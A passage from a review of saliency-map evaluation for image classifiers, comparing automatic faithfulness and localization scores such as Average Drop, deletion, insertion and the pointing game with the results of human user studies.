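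On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the VGG-16 network, Fake-CAM had a nearly perfect Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method, and 66.42% for Grad-CAM. But Fake-CAM's map looks like an evenly lit picture, and people would learn nothing about the classifier from it, so Average Drop cannot be a guide to what helps them.

Fake-CAM did clearly worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 32.87% against 11.12%. On insertion, where higher is better, it lost to Grad-CAM on five networks but won on VGG-16, by 35.70% to 19.56%. All but one of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied, so insertion restores them in an arbitrary order. Grad-CAM's ranking therefore did worse on VGG-16 than an order unrelated to the classifier.

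Poppi and colleagues proposed to combine Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the map's average brightness, and coherency is how similar the map stays when the method runs again on the masked picture. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}}$$

Fake-CAM is as bright as a map can be, which makes the middle term enormous and the score nearly zero. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) avoids this penalty with HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. HalfCAM dims the picture but leaves it recognisable, so Average Drop stays low, and complexity is only one half. At best this gives $3/(1+2+1) = 0.75$, which is about what the real methods score.

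Replacing Average Drop with ROAD in the formula solved the problem, since HalfCAM scored low on ROAD. Domeniconi and colleagues then checked the scores against a known answer. They trained networks to recognise small geometric shapes pasted onto crowded cartoon scenes. The scenes were unrelated to the shapes, so a faithful map had to mark the shape. Of all the scores they tried, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the true answer, and their revised combination had the highest. Researchers can therefore rule out some faithfulness scores without asking anyone to use a map. However, this test requires knowing in advance what the network is looking at, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

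### Thresholds and outlines in localization scores

Localization scores, which involve no removal, depend on how much of the map we keep and what we compare it with. Suppose an object fills 20% of a picture and a map ranks every pixel of the object above every pixel of the background. Intersection over union is 1 if we keep the top 20% of the map, but 0.5 if we keep the top 10% or the top 40%. We could compare the map with the object's exact area, its outline, a box around it or a point at its centre.

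Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, varied these choices on two sets of artificial shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, and on brain MRI and chest CT scans. They made all four formats from the same marked region and scored Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and plain gradient maps against each, once using the map's full range of values and once using only the pixels above a threshold. For the flat shapes, the two versions produced fairly similar rankings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Tau was 0.42 for the brain scans and the three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 for the chest scans. On the chest scans, three of the four methods best matched a different format when the version changed.

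These rankings compare pairings of methods and formats, so they don't show how often a different method would come first in a benchmark. They do show that a map's apparent strengths depend on the format and the threshold. Across ten thresholds, the pointing game was very stable because it uses only the map's peak. Intersection over union was moderately sensitive, and Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the marked area strays from the true one, was the most sensitive. Karagoz and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who thresholds a map report how the score changes with the threshold.

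### How common is disagreement?

The broadest comparison is *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), which benchmarks 17 saliency methods with 20 scores. Eleven of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness, six stability under small changes, and three complexity, meaning how concise and understandable a map is. For each method, the researchers tested whether scores of the same kind gave it ranks that were closer together than random ranks. The ranks usually were closer for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but for Occlusion, Gradient times Input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT they were significantly closer in only about 27% of cases.

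A statistical test on as few as three or six scores will often miss real agreement, so the scores weren't necessarily random in the other 73%. Still, if a paper reports one or two faithfulness scores for such a method, its conclusion could have been different with two others. Klein and colleagues found about the same amount of disagreement for every type of network and every set of images they tried, so choosing test images more carefully is unlikely to remove it.

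Other comparisons have found groups of scores that agree. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 scores on nine methods and found some so highly correlated that they may be redundant. *DocXEval* (2026), which covers models that read documents, reports strong correlations among five faithfulness scores. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. A result about one score in such a group probably holds for the others in it, at least on similar material.

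But scores can also agree and all be wrong. In the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, the three complexity scores almost always agreed. On all three, maps from Grad-CAM and its relatives scored as more complex than maps from most other methods, although they are soft blobs and many of the others look like scattered noise. The scores treat each pixel separately, so a compact patch of a thousand bright pixels counts as more complex than a few hundred specks spread across the picture, even though most viewers would surely find the patch easier to read.

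## Do localization scores predict how well people judge a classifier's answers?

A saliency map gets a high localization score when it marks the object a person would point to. If that is what people need from a map, they should judge a classifier's answers more accurately when its maps score well. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with online participants in the first user study of how much saliency maps help people classify ImageNet photographs.

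### Accepting or rejecting a label

The classifier was ResNet-34, introduced to participants as a robot called Sam. Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the label Sam had chosen and saw three typical pictures of that class. They then saw a photograph with Sam's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. The first group saw nothing else. The second group also saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM, and the third saw one from Extremal Perturbation. The fourth saw a map from a program that highlights whatever object stands out most in a picture. Instead of a map, the fifth saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, based on features from the network's last convolutional layer.

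Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with ImageNet photographs of everyday things and once with Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each version used 450 pictures. The classifier had labelled 150 correctly and 150 wrongly. The other 150 were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had changed the pixels slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. The classifier's confidence was often a poor guide to whether a label was right. Among the unaltered pictures, a third of the wrong labels had a confidence of at least 80%, and a third of the right ones had a confidence below 30%.

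Participants answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 without. Ten of the 40 had obvious answers and served as attention checks. Nguyen and colleagues dropped anyone who missed any check on ImageNet or more than two on Dogs. That left 161 submissions for ImageNet and 159 for Dogs, each with 30 scored answers. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
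|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the attribution maps made little difference to people's accuracy. Grad-CAM added about 0.1 percentage points and Extremal Perturbation added 1.4, while individual participants typically differed from their group's average by about 8 points. People did significantly better with the nearest training pictures than with Grad-CAM. On Dogs, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation maps or the nearest pictures than with the label and confidence alone. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right 67% of the time, and every group on Dogs was less accurate than that.

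Ordinary photographs are easier than this selection, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered pictures to match how often each kind of picture occurs in ImageNet. On this estimate, people were right 84.79% of the time with the label and confidence alone and 88.77% with a Grad-CAM map. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence would be right 80.79% of the time. The maps seem to raise accuracy by about four points, but almost all of that gain comes from pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence. People accepted 98% of those labels with a Grad-CAM map and 92% without one. Making people more willing to accept such labels raises average accuracy but is of little use to someone looking for mistakes.

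The nearest pictures could help people see that a label was wrong. When the classifier called a bee eater a lorikeet, for example, the three most similar lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. The heatmaps often highlighted only the main object, whether the label was right or wrong. On Dogs the nearest pictures had the opposite effect, because they often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants who were not dog experts could not tell the two apart.

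Experience with machine learning did not seem to make the maps more useful. In a follow-up on ImageNet, 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers did the same task, five with Grad-CAM and six with the nearest pictures. The Grad-CAM group averaged 68.00%, somewhat below lay participants who used Grad-CAM. The nearest-pictures group averaged 76.67%, close to lay participants who used the nearest pictures. These groups are very small, and no experts worked without an explanation, so the follow-up can't show whether Grad-CAM helped them.

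### A map made without the classifier

The salient-object map serves as a placebo. It is drawn without ResNet-34, by a separate network trained to find the most prominent object in a picture. Participants who saw it were told, like the other heatmap groups, that darker regions mattered more to Sam's decision. If people judge labels better because a map shows what the classifier relied on, they should do better with the real maps than with this one.

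Localization scores did not reliably predict how well people judged a classifier's answers. On ImageNet, the salient-object group scored 72.06%, against 72.58% for Grad-CAM and 73.85% for Extremal Perturbation, and the differences were not significant. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed an advantage of two or three points, but it would probably have detected a large benefit from information about the classifier. On Dogs, the salient-object group did significantly better than the Extremal Perturbation group.

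The salient-object maps may have helped without being informative about dogs. Half the labels on the unaltered dog pictures were right. People accepted 63% of these labels with a salient-object map, 69% with Grad-CAM and 73% with Extremal Perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the salient-object maps made people suspicious of the label because they looked poor, covering the whole dog or something irrelevant. Because so many labels in the test were wrong, this suspicion helped people judge them.

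The control also exposes a weakness of localization scores. A program trained to highlight the main object should often place its hottest point inside the human-drawn box, and so do well in the pointing game, even though its map contains no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues did not report localization scores for these maps, but if such a map scores well and people do about as well with it as with a real one, the score can't be measuring anything specific to explaining a classifier.

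The result holds for judging labels but may not extend to tasks about the AI itself. Müller found that real saliency maps helped people more than classifier-independent ones when they were predicting the classifier's answers, but not when they were classifying the picture themselves.

### Comparing scores with answers, picture by picture

Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on the 150 unaltered pictures in each collection that the classifier had labelled correctly. They computed three scores for each Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation map: intersection over union with the human-drawn box, a pass or fail on weakly supervised localization, and a hit or miss in the pointing game. They then correlated each score with how accurately people had judged the same pictures when shown those maps.

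For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.15 for weakly supervised localization and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on Dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation is weak, since 0.22 means that overlap with the box accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures ($0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). People often judged the label correctly when the overlap was below 0.2, which is what we would expect if they could see the object without a map. However, only about two people judged each picture with each kind of map, so the accuracies behind these correlations are noisy.

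The analysis also used people's accuracy with the map rather than how much the map improved it. A large, clear object is easy for a map to overlap and easy for a person to recognise, so a small positive correlation could appear even if nobody looked at the map. Subtracting the accuracy of people who judged the same picture without a map would remove this effect. The confidence score shown beside the label could also affect the correlation. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people accepted 98% of the correct labels when confidence was high but only 79% when it was below 30%, so the score may have influenced them more than the position of the heatmap.

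These correlations are across images, not across the methods a benchmark ranks. Someone choosing between Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation wants to know whether the method with the better average score helps people more, and two methods are too few to tell. Extremal Perturbation did slightly better in the pointing game in tests by Fong and colleagues. Its users also did slightly better on ImageNet but four points worse on Dogs, and neither difference was significant. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful. Localization scores might still have separated those methods from the two that remained.

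The study also did not test deletion, insertion or any other faithfulness score. Nourelahi and colleagues found that localization scores were only weakly related to deletion and insertion, so a poor result for the pointing game is only weak evidence about those two. The study is still easy to cite as evidence against all automatic evaluation scores, because its title and abstract refer to them in general.

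### When accepting is always the right answer

The most serious limit of the correlation analysis is that it includes only pictures the classifier labeled correctly, so the right response is always to accept the label. The correlations can therefore show whether people accept correct labels more often when the map covers the object, but not whether better-placed maps help people catch errors.

Doing better on one kind of picture can mean doing worse on the other. The table gives the results for the unaltered dog pictures, in per cent.

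| Shown besides label and confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| Salient-object map | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Three nearest training pictures | 79.56 | 33.01 |

The three kinds of map rank in opposite orders in the table's two columns. Extremal Perturbation did best on right labels, but its users missed about two thirds of the classifier's errors. The differences in the table seem to reflect how willing people were to say yes more than how well they could tell right labels from wrong ones. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM raised the share of right labels accepted from 85.62% to 89.14%, while the share of wrong labels rejected fell from 60.80% to 59.38%.

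Well-placed maps might make errors harder to catch. In one of the study's examples, the classifier mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, and both Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation highlighted the dog's face. Nguyen and colleagues think such maps persuaded people to accept wrong labels. A map with its hottest point on the face would normally count as a hit in the pointing game, because the face lies inside the box around the dog. If this happens often, good localization scores could accompany worse error detection, and an analysis restricted to correct labels would not show this. But the researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples are only suggestive.

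Some experimental evidence suggests that people trust a classifier more when its saliency maps make sense to them. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, asked people to work with classifiers that screened photographs for obesity or drowsiness. They made two sets of Grad-CAM maps, one from networks trained on photographs with backgrounds and one from networks trained with the backgrounds removed. The networks trained with backgrounds tended to rely on marginal details, and people rated their maps as harder to interpret. In a second experiment, with 209 participants, the more interpretable maps increased trust in the classifier on drowsiness, the harder of the two tasks. Simply showing a map lowered trust on that task, so the increase depended on how much sense the map made. The study measured trust and interpretability ratings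 but did not compare the maps with marked regions.

### Maps for wrong answers

Testing whether well-placed maps help people catch errors requires maps for wrong answers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) included them as part of a series of studies with nearly 1,000 participants, about 50 in each. It tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. Participants did not see the class names, so that they would have to use the explanations and not their own knowledge.

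In the agreement task, people saw ten predictions, half of them wrong, one at a time with an explanation for each. They rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, people believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. In the distinction task, people saw explanations for four possible classes of the same picture and had to pick the correct class. Kim and colleagues report that people were right only 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

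They then scored the Grad-CAM maps from both tasks with the pointing game, intersection over union and an "energy" version of the pointing game, which measures how much of the map's total brightness falls inside the marked region. In the agreement task, people's confidence had almost no correlation with the map's localization scores. In the distinction task, the scores had no meaningful relationship with people's choices.

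The supplementary material for *HIVE* suggests that the second result occurs because maps for different classes of the same picture get similar scores. When the classifier was right about an ImageNet photograph, the map for its answer hit the marked object 95% of the time, and the map for its second choice hit it 93% of the time. Intersection over union was 0.60 for both. Knowing which map was better placed would hardly help a person choose between them.

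The gap was wider for birds when the classifier was right, with hit rates of 92% and 74%. But when it was wrong, the map for the species it had chosen hit the bird 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the map for the true species. The map for the wrong answer therefore tended to score higher in the pointing game. The classifier's evidence for any species is probably somewhere on the bird, and the marked region covers the whole bird. To tell two similar species apart, a person needs to know which part of the bird matters and what it should look like, but the score doesn't measure whether a map shows either of these.

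HIVE partly fills the gap left by Nguyen and colleagues, since its agreement task included both right and wrong predictions. But it correlated localization with people's confidence, not their accuracy. People did not believe predictions more when the map was on the object, which is some evidence against the idea that well-placed maps are persuasive. The two findings may still be compatible, because someone who reads "malamute" and sees a malamute-like face highlighted has a reason to accept the prediction, whereas HIVE's participants had no name to compare with the highlighted region.

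### When people have to find something

Correlations like these can't separate the effect of a map's position from everything else that varies between pictures. Changing the map while keeping the picture the same is more informative. Most of the studies in Müller's review that varied the quality of the maps, including whether they marked areas people consider relevant, found little effect on performance. Müller cites an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. People already know where to look on a face, and the hard part is estimating an age from the wrinkles.

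The position of highlights matters more when people have to search for something. Müller also describes a visual quality-control experiment where people had to find faults. Highlights in the wrong place made them perform worse than no highlights, and did more harm than any other kind of system error. Earlier experiments on visual cues, including one on luggage screening, found similar harm. The highlights in the quality-control experiment were simulated, and Müller leaves open whether maps from real attribution methods would have the same effect. Still, a localization score seems most likely to predict human performance in search tasks.

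## Do faithfulness scores predict what people can do with a map?

Unlike localization scores, faithfulness scores such as deletion and insertion concern something people cannot see for themselves, namely which pixels the classifier's answer depends on. People need this information to work out how a classifier behaves, so if faithfulness scores predict human performance on any tasks, they should do so on AI-focused ones.

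Few researchers have checked whether faithfulness scores predict what people can do with a map. Of the 68 user studies that Müller reviewed, 14 compared people's performance with an automatic score of any kind. Müller concludes that the scores typically don't match people's performance, and cites four works on faithfulness scores. In one, people learned to predict a classifier's answers. In the other three, people had to recognise what a picture showed from the parts that a map ranked highest.

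### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online. Each person worked with one classifier that sorted pictures into two classes. They studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers to seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with fresh pictures. One group saw only the pictures and the answers. Six groups also saw a saliency map for each picture they studied, and each group's maps came from a different attribution method. An eighth group saw control maps that, like the salient-object maps in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, contain no information about the classifier.

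Nobody saw a map during the tests, because a map can give away the answer. Colin and colleagues imagine a method whose maps only encode the classifier's answer. People who saw such a map could predict every answer without learning anything about how the classifier works. With the maps hidden, people benefit only if they learned something general from the pictures they studied, such as that snow makes the classifier answer "wolf". The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a map helps someone who can look at it while deciding, as a doctor would.

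People might also predict the classifier's answers just by naming the animal. To prevent this, the researchers chose pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and naming the animal would give the right prediction only half the time. They also excluded anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or any of three attention checks. That left 723 people, about 30 for each combination of map type and classifier.

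Their measure, Utility, compares people who studied with maps to people who studied without them. After $K$ study pictures it is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after studying with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after studying without maps})}$$

and the overall Utility combines the three tests through the area under the curve of these ratios. With Grad-CAM maps, for example, people predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers of a classifier that sorted huskies from wolves. Without maps, the figures were 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The three ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average is 1.34, which is the Utility reported for Grad-CAM. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

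The highest possible Utility depends on how well people do without maps. With a classifier of leaves, the group without maps was right about 75% of the time, so a group that made no mistakes would have had a Utility of only 1.33. With the huskies and wolves, such a group would have reached 1.62. Comparing methods on the same classifier is therefore safer than comparing Utility across classifiers.

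### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first classifier was a new version of the biased one that tells huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae (birches and their relatives) and Celastraceae (spindle trees and theirs). Colin and colleagues chose these families because the outline of the leaf doesn't separate them, so people had to notice finer features, such as the veins or the leaf's edge. The third was ResNet-50, tested on two ImageNet classes it often confuses, red fox and kit fox. Here the maps were supposed to help people understand the classifier's mistakes.

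The table gives the Utility of each kind of map. An asterisk marks the methods with which people did significantly better than without maps.

| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
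| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps helped most with the biased classifier. Across the three tests, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 82% of its answers, compared with 62% for people who had studied without maps. On the leaf images, the best methods raised people's accuracy from 75% to 85%. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit for both classifiers, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful of the six.

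No method helped on the foxes. People correctly predicted 60% of the classifier's answers without maps, 60% with the plain gradient and 54% with Grad-CAM, and the differences among the eight groups were not significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a gain like the one on the huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues note that Shen and Huang had already found saliency maps unhelpful on ImageNet, in a study where people tried to guess which wrong label a classifier had given.

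The control maps tested whether any heatmap might help by making people look at the pictures more carefully. They did not raise accuracy noticeably for any classifier, so the gains on the first two probably came from information about the classifier. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is thin. People with control maps did slightly worse than people without maps on the huskies and foxes but slightly better on the leaves, and the paper doesn't report that any of these differences was significant.

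The time people took was not related to how useful the maps were. The Grad-CAM group was the fastest on the huskies and wolves, at 169 seconds on average, while groups with other methods took 208 to 221. It was also the fastest on the leaves, where three other methods helped people more.

The ranking of the methods changed with the classifier. The plain gradient was close to useless for the huskies and wolves but shared first place for the leaves, while Grad-CAM fell from first to the lower half. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. A plain gradient map breaks up a large patch of snow into scattered specks, so a viewer may not realise that the whole background matters. On a leaf, the same fine detail helps because it can pick out a vein or a notch that Grad-CAM's coarse grid would blur. If this is right, no fixed ranking of methods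 could match people's performance with both classifiers.

### Utility compared with deletion, insertion and muFidelity

Researchers can compute a faithfulness score separately for each classifier, so its ranking of methods can differ between classifiers. Colin and colleagues computed the deletion score for all six methods on all three classifiers. They subtracted each score from 1, so that a higher number meant a more faithful map, and plotted the results against Utility. If deletion predicted how much maps help people, the points would rise from left to right.

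Faithfulness scores did not predict how much the maps helped people. Colin and colleagues describe the relation as weak and possibly negative. On the huskies and leaves, the methods that helped people least had some of the best deletion scores. Deletion scores also could not explain why the maps failed on the foxes, since the maps there were not notably less faithful. The researchers repeated the comparison with insertion and muFidelity, and neither predicted Utility any better.

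The paper plots these comparisons with fitted lines but reports no correlation coefficients. The 18 points are also weaker evidence than they appear. On the foxes, the differences in Utility were not significant, so the order of the methods may be mostly chance. On the leaves, five of the six methods have a Utility between 1.10 and 1.13, so there is almost no order for a score to predict. The finding therefore depends heavily on the huskies and wolves, where Utility ranged from 1.06 to 1.34, and six methods are very few for estimating a correlation.

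Still, the result is a problem for anyone who picks a method by its deletion score. With the biased classifier, the choice of method changed how well people could predict the classifier's answers by up to 17 percentage points. An engineer looking for such a bias would want a score that ranks Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad highly, and there is no sign that the deletion score did so reliably.

Colin and colleagues also write that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make maps less useful. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they compared existing methods that differ in many ways, including sharpness, noise and resolution. To show that faithfulness itself does harm, someone would have to make the same kind of map more faithful and find that people did worse with it. The scores may also be biased. As Colin and colleagues mention, a test that removes pixels tends to favour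 methods that internally use the same replacement value as the test. In their study, Integrated Gradients started from a black image and Occlusion painted patches black, so a deletion test that also used black might have given both methods higher scores for reasons unrelated to how much their maps help people.

Fel (2024), one of the lead researchers, later summed up these results more pessimistically in a doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, saying that attribution methods are enough to identify biases in simple settings but do not work in complex ones. The fox results fit that summary better than the leaf results, where maps helped non-experts learn to predict a classifier that relied on subtle botanical features. Whether a task is complex may therefore matter less than whether people can recognise the relevant feature once a map shows them where it is. In further analyses, Colin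 and colleagues found that Utility was more closely related to the visual similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes than to faithfulness.

### Showing the same faces to people and to the classifier

In Colin and colleagues' study, deletion scores came from a classifier reacting to damaged pictures, while Utility scores came from people who studied intact pictures and predicted answers. Any of these differences could make the two scores disagree. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, removed most of them by giving people and a classifier the same damaged pictures and the same question.

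In one study, researchers used photographs of angry and happy faces and drew maps for an open-source classifier of facial expressions with three methods: the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation. For each map, they hid all but the highest-ranked pixels, making ten versions of every picture that showed between 5% and 60% of the pixels. In an online experiment, 62 people saw these versions from most to least masked and answered "happy", "angry" or "I don't know" each time. The classifier also labelled the masked faces.

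In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, a longer account of the experiment, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) explain why they chose faces. With ordinary photographs, maps often just mark where the object is and may look good for that reason alone. Everyone knows where the face is in a portrait, so a map has to show which parts of the face reveal the expression.

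People did best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Once more than 45% were visible, people recognised the expression reliably with all three methods. People also chose "I don't know" less often with Guided Backpropagation than with the plain gradient. When between 6% and 15% of the pixels were visible, almost twice as many people gave an answer.

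The order of the methods by the classifier's accuracy changed with mask size. At some sizes the classifier was most accurate with the plain gradient, the method people did worst with. Biessmann and Refiano then used a finer measure, ranking the methods for each picture by how much probability the classifier gave to the correct expression. Even then, the methods did not differ significantly at most mask sizes. Guided Backpropagation, the method people did best with, had a slight advantage when 19% or 26% of the pixels were visible.

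This comparison is unusually direct because people and the classifier both have to name the expression in faces masked using the same maps. The classifier's test closely resembles insertion, since both measure how well the top-ranked pixels support the right answer. However, it uses a black mask and measures accuracy at separate steps, while insertion uses a blurred canvas and the area under a curve. If even this score cannot reproduce people's ranking, ordinary insertion may not either.

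However, the classifier was so weak that the lack of a clear order among the methods in its results is hard to interpret. On the full photographs, it recognised the expression in only 59% of 114 faces. Always answering "happy" would have been right for 61%, since 69 of the faces were happy. Oddly, the classifier did better with about 30% of the pixels visible than on the full photographs. It also gave only one prediction for each masked picture, whereas human accuracy was averaged over 62 people. A better classifier, tested on more pictures, might have ranked the methods consistently.

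The task also limits what we can conclude from the human result, because people could recognise an expression without learning anything about the classifier. In an image-focused task like this one, the method that leaves the most recognisable picture does best, even if its maps don't reflect what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and the edges of a mouth and eyes make a good sketch of a smile. It has also failed a sanity check that tests whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned.

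However, when the classifier was wrong about a face, people who saw the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation gave the same wrong answer more often than people who saw those chosen by the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as people following the algorithm's mistakes, but the masked faces appeared without the classifier's answer, so people could not copy it. The visible pixels may have suggested the wrong expression, or people may have given more wrong answers because they chose "I don't know" less often.

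### Guessing food and animals from fragments

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment of the same type in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*. They adapted Peekaboom, an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and another guesses what it shows, by replacing the first player with an attribution method. About 3,200 online workers first saw the 5% of a picture's pixels that the method ranked highest, and chose from several labels or "I don't know". If they were wrong or unsure, they saw more of the picture. Ten workers judged each combination of photograph and method, using 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals.

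Lu and colleagues tested saliency maps for a ResNet-50 classifier from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, with a random ranking as a baseline. They plotted people's accuracy against the share of pixels visible and took the area under the curve, so a method scored well if people recognised the picture when few pixels were visible.

They compared this with four automatic scores based on the classifier's accuracy. One keeps the top-ranked pixels and hides the rest, much as insertion does. Another removes the top-ranked pixels, as deletion does. For each of the other two, they kept or removed the top-ranked pixels in the training pictures, trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on intact photographs. The removal version is a variant of ROAR, which also alters the test pictures. The table shows the areas for the food photographs.

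| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (higher is better) | 0.639 | 0.469 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.334 |
| Top pixels kept (higher is better) | 0.669 | 0.340 | 0.265 | 0.316 | 0.136 |
| Top pixels removed (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.140 |
| Top pixels kept, retrained (higher is better) | 0.667 | 0.494 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.340 |
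| Top pixels removed, retrained (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.140 | 0.258 | 0.346 | 0.366 |

When people and the classifier both saw the top-ranked pixels, both did best with Grad-CAM and worst with the random ranking. The rank correlation between their orders is 0.9 for both the food and the animals. Removing the top-ranked pixels gave a very different order, with Grad-CAM last for the food, behind even the random ranking, and next to last for the animals. The rank correlation between this order and people's is 0 for the food and 0.3 for the animals. Without the random ranking, which is an easy case, these correlations fall to −0.2 and −0.4, while the correlation for the score that keeps the top pixels is still 0.8 on both collections.

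Lu and colleagues stress that no automatic score exactly reproduced people's ranking of the methods, and Müller cites their study as evidence that automatic scores and human results diverge. That reading is fair for the score that resembles deletion, but three of the four automatic scores ranked the methods much as people did. The study is therefore also some of the best evidence that a faithfulness score can predict how well people perform a task.

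The shape of the maps probably explains much of this. Grad-CAM marks connected regions because it works on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells for this network. A connected region is much easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels, which the other methods rank highly. Removing scattered pixels may damage the whole picture as added noise would, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such noise is why the score agrees so badly with people. If the noise confuses the classifier, scattered maps will score well on deletion even though people find them the hardest to use.

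The good agreement on kept pixels can also be explained simply by how similar the human task and the automatic score were. Both measure how early a person or a classifier can name a picture as the top-ranked pixels appear. Colin and colleagues found no such agreement between insertion and Utility, but their participants had a quite different task: they had to learn a rule about the classifier and apply it to new pictures. A score may predict performance well only on tasks that resemble it.

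Even on this task, most of the agreement comes from Grad-CAM. Biessmann and Refiano also tested the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and people again did better with Guided Backpropagation, on both the food and the animals. The classifier did slightly better with Guided Backpropagation on the food (0.340 against 0.316) but with the plain gradient on the animals (0.354 against 0.311). A different classifier's results for these two methods were therefore also inconsistent, even though it was tested on far more pictures, so the weakness of the face classifier is probably not the whole reason for its unstable rankings.

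*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. Doing the same in this study, by subtracting the area for removed pixels from the area for kept pixels, ranks the methods in exactly the same order as the area for kept pixels alone. The methods differ much more in the kept-pixel area than in the removed-pixel area, so the kept-pixel score, which matched people well, outweighs the removed-pixel score, which matched them badly.

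### When people and the classifier agree

The fourth study that Müller's review cites for divergence is Müller's own, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023). It compared Grad-CAM with XRAI, which divides a picture into segments and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients values. It used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Participants saw a word such as "lighthouse", then the top-ranked 5% of a photograph with everything else black, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

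In the first experiment, with 24 people, the wrong words could come from any of the other classes, so people could often rule them out by colour or texture alone. The second experiment, with 24 new people, used only the most similar wrong word, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers also showed people segments based on where an earlier group had looked, and others based on outlines that the same group had drawn around the parts they considered most relevant. The table gives the percentage of errors in the second experiment.

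| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |
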